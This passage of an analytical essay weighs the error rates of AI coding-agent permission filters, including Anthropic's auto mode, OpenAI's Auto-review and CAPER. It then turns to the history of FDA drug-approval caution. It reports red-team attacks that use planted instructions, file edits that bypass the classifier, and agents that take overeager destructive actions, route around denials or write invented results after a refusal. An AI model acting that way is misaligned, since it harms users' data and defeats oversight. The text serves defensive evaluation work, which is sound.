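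If a false block wastes six minutes, these ratios mean that the full pipeline suits harms equal to about 5 to 780 hours of lost work. Losing a scratch file falls well below that range, while losing a production database with no backup, at 2,000 hours, falls well above it. The full pipeline therefore looks sensible for ordinary mistakes but too lax for the worst ones, where the first stage alone would be the better filter. Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

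Both limits move almost in inverse proportion to the base rate:

| Base rate | Full pipeline is best when R is between | Share of its blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 and 780 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 and 7,800 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 480 and 78,000 | 0.2% |

Two sources offer some evidence about which row is realistic. In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewing model denied 7. Even if every denial was correct and the model caught only 90% of harmful requests, there would be about 8 harmful requests in 10,000 actions, excluding any harm inside the sandbox. The second source suggests a lower rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff testing the system. That is fewer than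 1 alert per 10,000 sessions, and each session contains many actions. But the monitor targeted signs of misalignment, so it may have missed honest mistakes like deleting the wrong branch.

The lower limit on R hardly depends on the uncertain miss rate. Raising that rate from 9% to 30% raises the limit only from 44 to 57. The upper limit depends heavily on how many dangerous actions the first stage caught and the second stage released, which was five or six. With two such actions the upper limit would be about 21,000, and with ten about 4,200.

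A filter can also deny actions often without preventing any harm. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is working. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 classified actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial even if the agent never attempts anything harmful.

### Tests on synthetic harms

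Real dangerous actions are so scarce that developers test filters on synthetic ones. OpenAI did this in April 2026 for Auto-review, the reviewing model in Codex, because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that the model denied 90.3% of synthetic "overeager" actions, in which the agent moves data it shouldn't, weakens security or does something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload files. When the test also included attacks aimed at destructive deletion and data tampering, the denial rate fell to 90.2%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the model's assessment that the cases it allowed weren't serious.

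Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The implied refusal rate of about 0.9% is the closest figure to a false-block rate that OpenAI has published. It isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because the Codex sandbox already lets routine actions through and Auto-review handles only the more unusual ones that remain.

Synthetic cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Auto mode missed 17% of the real dangerous actions and 5.7% of the synthetic ones, but the two sets also contained different kinds of actions. The synthetic cases were all data leaks, while most of the real ones involved an agent trying too hard to be helpful. A leak to an unknown server looks suspicious whatever the user asked for, but a filter can only tell that a deletion goes slightly too far by checking it against the request.

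A filter's score also depends on whether the test counts actions or sessions. Auto-review scored 96.1% on an OpenAI benchmark that measures whether the model would reject at least one action in a session. A model that caught only two-thirds of harmful actions would also score about 96% on sessions with three harmful actions each, if its errors were independent.

Anthropic also had an outside company, Apollo Research, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't publish a false-block rate with these figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier got better at recognizing attacks or just blocked more actions overall.

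### Comparing the filter with people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the filter replaces. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement over running with no checks. It also called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, though by August it had evidence that few people do so.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17%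 early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The gap is too large to be chance, and the decline over a session fits what psychologists have found about searching for rare targets. Still, the testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing to lose, so a developer reviewing a command against their own database would probably do better than 13.6%. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier. The study doesn't count the safe commands that each side refused, so it can't show how often either one blocked good actions.

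Anthropic's other comparison uses real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The users had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

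These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the result could reverse across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve each step by hand may be doing riskier work. The tester study is stronger evidence that auto mode catches more than people do, because both judged the same commands.

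### Ambiguous requests and edits the filter never sees

The worst results for auto mode come from outside the company. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. They varied how precisely each request named its target and placed the right targets beside near-identical ones that the agent had to leave alone. The agent worked in isolated containers with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

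Of the 253 actions, 142 were harmful, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. The rate was this high partly because 93 of the actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier, so auto mode allowed all 51 harmful edits. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored object, it often opened the file that listed the objects and removed the entry there.

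On the 160 actions that the classifier did see, it blocked 27 of the 91 harmful ones (29.7%) and missed the other 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%), so it was slightly more likely to block a safe action than a harmful one. Its d′ on these cases was about zero, which means that changing the threshold would not help it tell harmful actions from safe ones. The likely reason is that the classifier doesn't see tool results, which may be the only place that shows whether a job belongs to the user or to a colleague.

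There are two reasons not to rely on the exact figures. A Claude model judged which actions were harmful, although a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The agent also retried blocked restarts one at a time, and each retry counted as another action, which inflated the number of false blocks. But neither problem is big enough to explain the difference between chance performance and Anthropic's March results.

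Ji and colleagues say that their rates and the 17% aren't directly comparable. This is because 56% of the actions in their test were harmful, against perhaps 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use. The higher base rate is also why 55% of auto mode's blocks were correct in the test, compared with 2% at the ordinary rate, even though both of its error rates were far worse in the test. The base rate was high because the requests were unusual. In a larger test with no confirmation step, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that agents given vague instructions acted on the wrong target or did more than they should in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

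The unreviewed edits are a more general problem. If a share u of harmful actions bypasses the classifier and it misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is

u + (1 − u)m.

In the stress test, u was 51 out of 142, or 36%. Combined with Anthropic's 17%, that would make the overall miss rate about 47%. The share is surely lower in ordinary programming, where most edits change source code that version control can restore. It could be high in projects whose files directly control running systems. Claude Code now sends edits to certain protected files to the classifier, but other edits in the project folder still skip it. Auto-review has a similar limit, because OpenAI designed it to review only requests to leave the sandbox.

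### Reading the published rates together

| Test | Harmful actions came from | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Employees' sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users approved |
| Anthropic, tester study | Planted, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not published |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | Ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
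| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The miss rate rises as harmful actions look more like safe ones. It is lowest for planted commands, higher for employees' real mishaps, and highest for near-identical targets. A team choosing a filter should therefore look for the row most like its own work. A web developer who gives precise instructions might reasonably start by assuming a 17% miss rate, but an operations team that tells an agent to "clean up the old jobs" on a shared cluster should expect a much higher one.

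These results also call for some caution because the developers of both filters evaluated their own products, picked the cases and decided what to publish, although Anthropic did publish an unflattering 17%. Anthropic also commissioned an outside tester, Trajectory Labs, to attack both companies' agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But the average success rate against Claude models with no filter was only 0.09%, so the filter had almost nothing to stop and the test could show little about how well it works. In the same test, Auto-review cut the success rate against OpenAI's model from 19% to 5.8%, which looks much weaker than the 99.3% that OpenAI reported on attacks it created itself. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted that auto mode is better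 than constant approval prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions.

### Blocked actions have no known outcome

A team measuring its own filter will probably start with its logs. These show what happened after each action the filter allowed, but not what a blocked action would have done.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court wants to predict which defendants would fail to appear for trial, but if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have appeared. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve. Medicine has a related problem called verification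 bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If only patients with a suspicious scan get a biopsy, the cancers the scan missed go unrecorded and the scan looks better than it is.

For a filter, the usual fix is to have people review the blocked actions and label each one safe or harmful, but small labelling errors can badly distort the estimated miss rate. Suppose a filter with auto mode's error rates handles a million actions, 100 of them harmful. It stops 83 of the harmful actions, misses 17 and blocks about 4,000 safe ones. If the reviewers mislabel one in ten of those safe actions as harmful, they will count about 483 stopped harms and estimate a miss rate of 3.4% instead of 17%.

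Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by writing down in advance which targets each request covered, so they could score a blocked action as easily as an allowed one, but their workload was artificial. A team can get closer to its real work by replaying a random sample of blocked actions in a disposable copy of the system, where a deletion does no damage. Replaying won't settle every case, because the copy can show what a command deletes but not whether a colleague needed it. The team could also let a random sample of blocked actions run on the real system, but only if it is certain it can undo them.

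### Approved actions aren't always safe

Users' past approvals and refusals are also an unreliable guide to which actions are safe and which are harmful. OpenAI's 99.1% depends on treating approved actions as safe, since it measures agreement with requests that users had approved. The tester study suggests that people also approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown, so some of Auto-review's apparent false blocks may have been correct.

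This hardly affects the false-block rate when harm is rare. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and users approved 86% of those, harmful requests could make up at most about a tenth of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused.

The damage to the miss rate is greater, because the harms that people refuse tend to be easy for a classifier to catch too. In the tester study, auto mode missed only 6 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused, or 4%, but 110 of the 910 that they approved, or 12%. A team that built its test set from refusals alone would have concluded that the filter missed 4% of dangerous commands, when it missed 11% of all those in the study.

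Anthropic's 52 real cases are partly exposed to the same bias. Some came from actions that an employee refused on the spot. Others were discovered only afterwards, which reduces the bias, but the sample can't include harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be most likely to miss those.

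## Reducing both errors at once

Moving a filter's threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Making the filter better at telling harmful actions from good ones raises the whole ROC curve and can reduce both. A designer can also make each mistake less harmful without changing the error rates.

### Running the command before approving it

The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes the output of an earlier build and then rebuilds the program, but the project's Makefile defines what "clean" deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where an agent proposes this command. In one it deletes only a build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history. A classifier that reads only the request and the command gets identical input in both cases, so no threshold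 can separate them.

Their system, CAPER, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the sealed-off environment where the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of changed files, secrets read and attempted connections.
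4. A language model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, the container keeps the changes and the agent gets the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

This adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The model's own decision typically takes about three seconds, with or without the report.

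### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects. In each task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as deploying the project, and names a tool to run. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. Every dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Blocking that command in a twin is always a false block, so nobody has to guess what the blocked action would have done.

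They then gave the same approving model different amounts of evidence:

| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% | 0.1 |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% | 0.6 |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% | 1.5 |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% | 3.7 |

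The d′ column assumes normal distributions and counts every dangerous task that ended without harm as a catch. This counting inflates d′ in all four rows, because 28% of the dangerous tasks ended without harm even with no approver, but it doesn't change the order of the rows.

Adding the conversation mostly made the approver stricter. It prevented harm in 27 more dangerous tasks but also blocked 10 more safe twins. The approver still distinguished the two so poorly that, if its threshold were raised until it blocked only 1% of the safe twins, it would catch fewer than 5% of the dangerous tasks.

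For the predicted effects, a model read the command and the files it referred to, then described what would probably happen. This did improve discrimination, since harm fell while false blocks stayed the same, but the approver remained too unsure to let the safe twins through. The model couldn't read compiled programs at all, and the approver blocked every twin that used one. (The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, so it is weak evidence that predictions prevent more harm than observation does.)

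Observed effects removed most of that doubt. With them, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in only one of the 102 twins. When the experimenters removed the part of the report of effects that showed how a file's contents had changed, harm rose to 13.7%, because an overwritten file then showed up only as a change in size.

A stronger model did not make up for the lack of observed effects. Trębacz and colleagues say that more powerful reviewing models are better at judging both risk and the user's intention, but in CAPER's tests, a weaker approver and a stronger one both had a d′ of about 0.6 when they saw only the conversation. With observed effects, the weaker one reached about 2.1 and the stronger one 3.7. The weaker model also became more permissive, so its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9% while harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.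 Better discrimination makes it possible to reduce both errors, but the designer may still have to move the threshold to do so.

These tasks suit CAPER unusually well, because its developers designed them to hide the harm from anyone reading the command. CAPER's advantage was smaller on SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks that another team built. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode (running on an OpenAI model instead of its usual classifier) and 19.7% with no approver. SABER has no safe twins, so it can't be used to measure a false-block rate. However, the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with CAPER and 57.4% without an approver, which suggests that CAPER prevented some useful work.

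### Effects a sandbox can't undo or explain

Restoring a snapshot reverses only what happened inside the container. If an agent tries to delete branches on a shared server while the network is off, CAPER can record the attempted connection but can't determine which branches would be deleted. If the network is on, CAPER can't restore the deleted branches. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a recording program that returns placeholder responses, so that the approver at least sees the request.

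CAPER also covers only shell commands. If the agent writes harmful code into a file, the harm will show up when a later command runs that code. But CAPER doesn't test edits that do damage by themselves, such as overwriting a configuration file. Edits of this kind made up more than a third of the harmful actions in Ji and colleagues' stress test of auto mode.

Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about CAPER and adapted to it. The low error rates are therefore evidence about accidents and fixed traps, and may not hold against determined attackers.

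Even with better sandboxing, an effects report would show what a command did but not whether the user wanted it. This gap hardly mattered for the 102 dangerous tasks, because no user had asked for the damage. An approver that saw the effects and the command, but not the user's request, left harm in only 1.0% of them and blocked no twins. In ordinary work, one user may ask for a deletion that would be a disaster for another. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode came from misreading consent, and those would probably remain.

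### Adding context to auto mode

Extra context helps a filter distinguish safe actions from harmful ones only if that context differs between them. Anthropic added some context of this kind after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier's input now shows whether a code repository is public or private, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. It also shows whether any unsaved work exists before a command that could discard it.

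The source of the context also matters. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) warns that showing a monitor more information can expose it to planted instructions, raise its cost and slow it down. Anthropic avoids some of these problems by having Claude Code itself check for unsaved work and pass the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't need to trust the agent's account or read a web page.

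Apollo then tested the strengthened classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers the old and new attacks together. The results on the unseen attacks are good evidence that Anthropic hadn't simply tuned the classifier to Apollo's examples.

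These figures don't measure false blocks, though. If the old version blocked 0.4% of safe actions, as in March, Anthropic could have cut the miss rate by the same amount just by lowering the threshold until the classifier blocked about 0.9% of safe actions, assuming normally distributed scores. The kind of context Anthropic added probably made the classifier better at distinguishing harmful actions from safe ones, but we can't tell how much better without a new false-block rate. The 7% also applies only to deliberately malicious test cases, not to an agent's ordinary mistakes.

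### Making a false block cheaper

A false block does much less damage if the agent can continue without the user. Claude Code and Codex return a reason for each refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. After the seven denials in their snapshot, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

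For example, in one of CAPER's tests, a user asked for a database migration, and the tool that performed it also dropped three tables. CAPER detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, blocked the command and gave the reason. The agent then read the migration script, made a backup, and ran only the part the user needed.

Recovering from false blocks can save a lot of time. Take the earlier filter with d′ = 4, a base rate of 0.001 and a missed harm 1,000 times as bad as a false block, and suppose a false block wastes six minutes. Over 10,000 actions, the two kinds of error together waste about 45 hours. If the agent recovers from four false blocks in seven, taking 30 seconds each time, the average false block wastes just under three minutes and the total falls to 34 hours. Because false blocks now waste less time, a missed harm is about 2,100 times as bad as a false block,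 and the filter should be stricter. Lowering the threshold to its new best value brings the total down to 31 hours and cuts the miss rate from 2.3% to 1.4%.

Agents don't always recover from a blocked action, however. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small models on simulated customer-service tasks, with a filter that enforced written policies. When the agents received only a notice of refusal, they later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the denied actions. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, this rose to 9.1%, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Sankar and colleagues didn't count cases where an agent reached its goal through a different action, and some of the denied actions had no permissible version. But a designer shouldn't assume that a small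 model will recover half the time.

The filter could sometimes supply the correction. In the same study, 252 denials were due to a wrong value in the request, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. An automatic search found a permitted version of the request in 88 of these cases, usually within a few milliseconds. The search ran after the tasks had ended, so the experiment didn't show whether agents would have used the suggestions well.

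A badly delivered refusal can cause a new harm. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) compared ways of telling a coding agent that it couldn't access some data. With one, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. With another, it kept repeating the request and, in a third to a half of the runs, wrote a file of invented results. The samples are tiny, but invented results that look like finished work are worse than an interruption.

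Agents that keep working after a block also use up time and money. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents with and without strict limits on network access, file changes and privileges. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable under the limits, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. In most of the extra failures, they ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution, and even successful runs used 26% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). The agents got only bare error messages, so explaining why an action was blocked might have saved some of that effort. Still, a team that ignores the blocks its agents recover from will underestimate how much time and money its filter uses up.

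The agent's new route may also be less safe than the old one. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovering from a failed step sometimes dropped a protection that was in the original plan. It also found that, for some models, blocking worked better when combined with help in recovering. To guard against less safe routes, OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround after a denial. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to ask the user.

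### Stopping after repeated denials

An agent that is allowed to retry has more chances to get a harmful action past the filter. If the filter misses 17% of harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% over three independent attempts and 98% over 20. The filter's errors on similar actions are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but retries clearly need some limit.

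Codex and Claude Code both interrupt the agent after three denials in a row. Codex also interrupts it after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews, and applies both limits within a single turn of the conversation. Random false blocks would almost never trigger the limit of three. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance that three particular safe actions in a row are all blocked is about one in 16 million if the errors are independent. Three denials in a row therefore usually have a common cause. The agent may keep trying to do something it shouldn't, or, as Anthropic's documentation suggests, the classifier may lack information about the company's systems. A person can tell which it is and fix it.

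During an unattended run, there may be nobody to step in. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. That saves more of the overnight work, but it removes the cap on further attempts in the sessions with the least supervision. A team that runs agents overnight on anything valuable should add its own limit.

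### Backups and the remaining questions

Backups make missed harms less serious, as in the earlier example of a production database, but only if somebody notices the damage while the backup still exists.

CAPER's experiments included YoloFS, a system that left this to the agent. YoloFS runs each command on a staged copy of the files, shows the agent a summary of the changes, and lets it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. YoloFS normally has a person review the changes before they become permanent, but the test left out that step, so the result mainly shows that an agent can't be relied on to judge the damage it has done.

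Some requests will still need a person to decide. In OpenAI's snapshot, users had to answer three prompts with the reviewing model, instead of 720 without it. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so someone who sees three will probably read them more carefully than someone who sees hundreds. Those three are also much more likely to involve real danger, which makes the danger easier to spot.

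The user's answer should apply only to the case in question. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewing model can still refuse it if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. If the agent keeps making the same harmless request, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve it, for example by letting the agent write to a particular scratch folder. The request then never reaches the reviewer, so the reviewer's threshold can stay the same for everything else.

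## How US drug approval became cautious and was then relaxed

The FDA has screened new medicines since 1938, and for most of that time researchers have argued about both its false blocks (rejecting or delaying good drugs) and its missed harms (approving harmful ones). Congress made the screening much stricter in 1962. The FDA has since relaxed it several times, sometimes because evidence showed that a requirement was unnecessary and sometimes because of deadlines or political pressure.

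### Thalidomide and the change of default

Under the 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling by default. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States, where Merrell had given the drug to doctors to try on patients.

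Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, aimed largely at high prices, but it was making little progress. After the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed a version of the bill within three months. Under the resulting Kefauver-Harris amendments, new drugs could no longer go on sale by default; the FDA had to approve them first. Companies also had to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked, and the FDA took the plural to mean at least two trials.

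The thalidomide disaster explains why Congress acted, but it was poor evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

FDA officials also had personal reasons to be cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, said he couldn't find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, attribute the difference to how visible each error is. A bad drug has identifiable victims, and Congress can punish the officials who approved it. Patients who die while a good drug is under review usually can't be distinguished from others who died of the disease.

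### The drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs this caution kept off the market. In a 1973 article, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, then projected it forward as if Congress had never passed the amendments. The model predicted about 40 new drugs a year, roughly the old rate, but the actual number was about 16.

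A fall in new drugs does little harm if the missing drugs would have been useless, so Peltzman also looked at sales. He reasoned that doctors gradually stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so if the old rules had let many of these through, the market shares of drugs launched before 1962 should have grown more slowly than those of later drugs. He found little difference and concluded that the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

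That test relies on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work, which is hard when many patients recover anyway. The amendments also made the FDA check the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had ruled 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This suggests that doctors had been slow to reject ineffective products, but it doesn't refute Peltzman's estimate for new drugs, because many of the products were combinations or minor variants of other drugs.

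William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain instead of using a model. Britain had lighter checks before a drug went on sale. Wardell examined new drugs in nine areas of medicine from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States, and drugs that reached both countries usually reached Britain first. He called this the "drug lag", and he and his colleague Louis Lasagna developed the argument in a 1975 book.

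Donald Kennedy, then the FDA's commissioner, replied in a 1978 article, "A Calm Look at 'Drug Lag'". He argued that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, that other countries had experienced it too, and that the supply of important new drugs had held up. This was a serious problem for Peltzman, whose model would attribute any fall in new drugs after 1962 to the amendments, even if something else had caused it. Thalidomide itself, for example, had made companies and doctors everywhere more careful.

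Another 1978 study, by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from these shared causes. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They attributed most of the difference to the amendments, which they estimated had roughly doubled the cost of producing a new drug. Since Britain had also tightened its rules after thalidomide, the comparison may understate the effect of regulation. The drug lag was therefore real, but much of the decline that Peltzman blamed on the law would probably have happened anyway.

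Even the best examples of the lag had complications. Britain had several beta blockers, a class of heart drug, years before the United States did, and later trials showed that some of them prevented deaths after heart attacks. But one of the British drugs, practolol, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, and the FDA had never approved it. An agency that delays every drug will avoid some disasters like this, and a fair estimate of the lag's effects has to count the harm avoided.

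### AIDS patients make the delay visible

Someone who died of a heart attack in 1975 had no way of knowing that a drug sold in Britain might have prevented it, but AIDS patients in the 1980s knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. Many expected to die before the FDA approved them. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters organised by the activist group ACT UP surrounded the agency's headquarters. Later that month the FDA issued rules to speed up the approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The Reagan administration had been preparing these rules as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

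In 1992 the FDA went further and created accelerated approval. For a serious disease, a company could win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate, a measurement such as a blood count or tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if that trial failed. In effect, the agency lowered its threshold for approving a drug and added a second check afterwards.

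Protests had put pressure on the FDA to use surrogate measures, and this worked well for HIV. Later trials confirmed that patients stayed healthier when a drug kept the amount of virus in their blood low. That evidence justified keeping the measure, and the FDA came to accept it as grounds for full approval.

Some activists also began to worry about missed harms. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to grant accelerated approval to saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs, without a larger trial. Its members feared that patients would take the drug for years without finding out how well it worked. Other AIDS groups strongly disagreed.

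### User fees and review clocks

A shortage of staff caused part of the delay. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The fee for a full application was $100,000 at first and $573,500 by 2004. By 2002, fees covered 47% of what the agency spent on reviewing applications. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005 (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007, *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*).

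In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and on 90% of priority applications within six months. The programme expired every five years unless Congress renewed it, so the FDA could lose the companies' fees if it missed these goals.

A rejection letter listing the problems with a drug also counted as acting on it. The agency could therefore meet its goals without approving anything, and patients still waited much longer than the deadlines suggest. Under the first version of the act, only 14% of the standard drugs that were eventually approved got approval within 12 months.

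Berndt and colleagues estimated how much the act shortened approval times. They used 662 approvals from 1979 onwards and adjusted for the type of drug, its priority status and other differences. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the act. If that trend had continued, the average would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002, but it fell to 14.2. They therefore attributed 6.2 months of the ten-month drop to the act, a share they rounded up to two-thirds.

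The estimate assumes that nothing else sped up reviews after 1992. It also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the deadlines, because both arrived together. This matters because extra reviewers can make a filter faster without making it less accurate, while a deadline may push the same reviewers to decide before they are ready.

### Weighing the lives gained and lost

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, asked whether the faster reviews were worth the risk. They estimated that the act gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most about 56,000. (Philipson worked as an adviser to the FDA's commissioner during part of the research.)

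Nobody counted the patients behind the larger figures. For each drug, the researchers estimated how much later it would have reached the market without the act and shifted its sales by that delay. They then calculated what companies and patients would have lost, which came to between $18 billion and $31 billion in total, and divided this by $100,000 for each year of life. About $11 billion of it was profit for drug companies. The result looks much less decisive if only the gains to patients count, or if a year of life is worth $300,000, the top of the researchers' own range:

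| Gains counted | Life-years at $100,000 each | Life-years at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and patients | 180,000–310,000 | 60,000–103,000 |
| Patients only | 70,000–190,000 | 23,000–63,000 |

To estimate the losses, Philipson and colleagues looked at nine drugs that companies submitted under the act and later withdrew for safety reasons. The FDA had received reports of 3,252 deaths among people taking these drugs, and the researchers estimated that these people would otherwise have lived a combined 55,600 more years. They call this an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the drugs helped nobody, caused every reported death and would never have reached the market without the act.

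But doctors report only a fraction of the deaths that drugs cause, and few would have thought to report a heart attack in an older patient taking a painkiller. Vioxx, one such painkiller, accounts for 1,349 of the deaths in the calculation. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 30% of those 88,000 people died, and each lost 16 years of life as in Philipson and colleagues' figures, patients lost over 400,000 years of life to Vioxx alone, which is more than the highest estimate of the act's benefits.

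Without the act, the FDA would probably still have approved Vioxx, but later. Vioxx was on sale for a little over five years, so if the act brought it to market six months sooner, the act caused about a tenth of the damage, or roughly 40,000 years. The act still probably did more good than harm, but these numbers can't show by how much. Philipson and colleagues found that 2–3% of new drugs were later withdrawn both before and after 1992, although with so few withdrawals they could easily have missed a real increase.

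### Approvals just before a deadline

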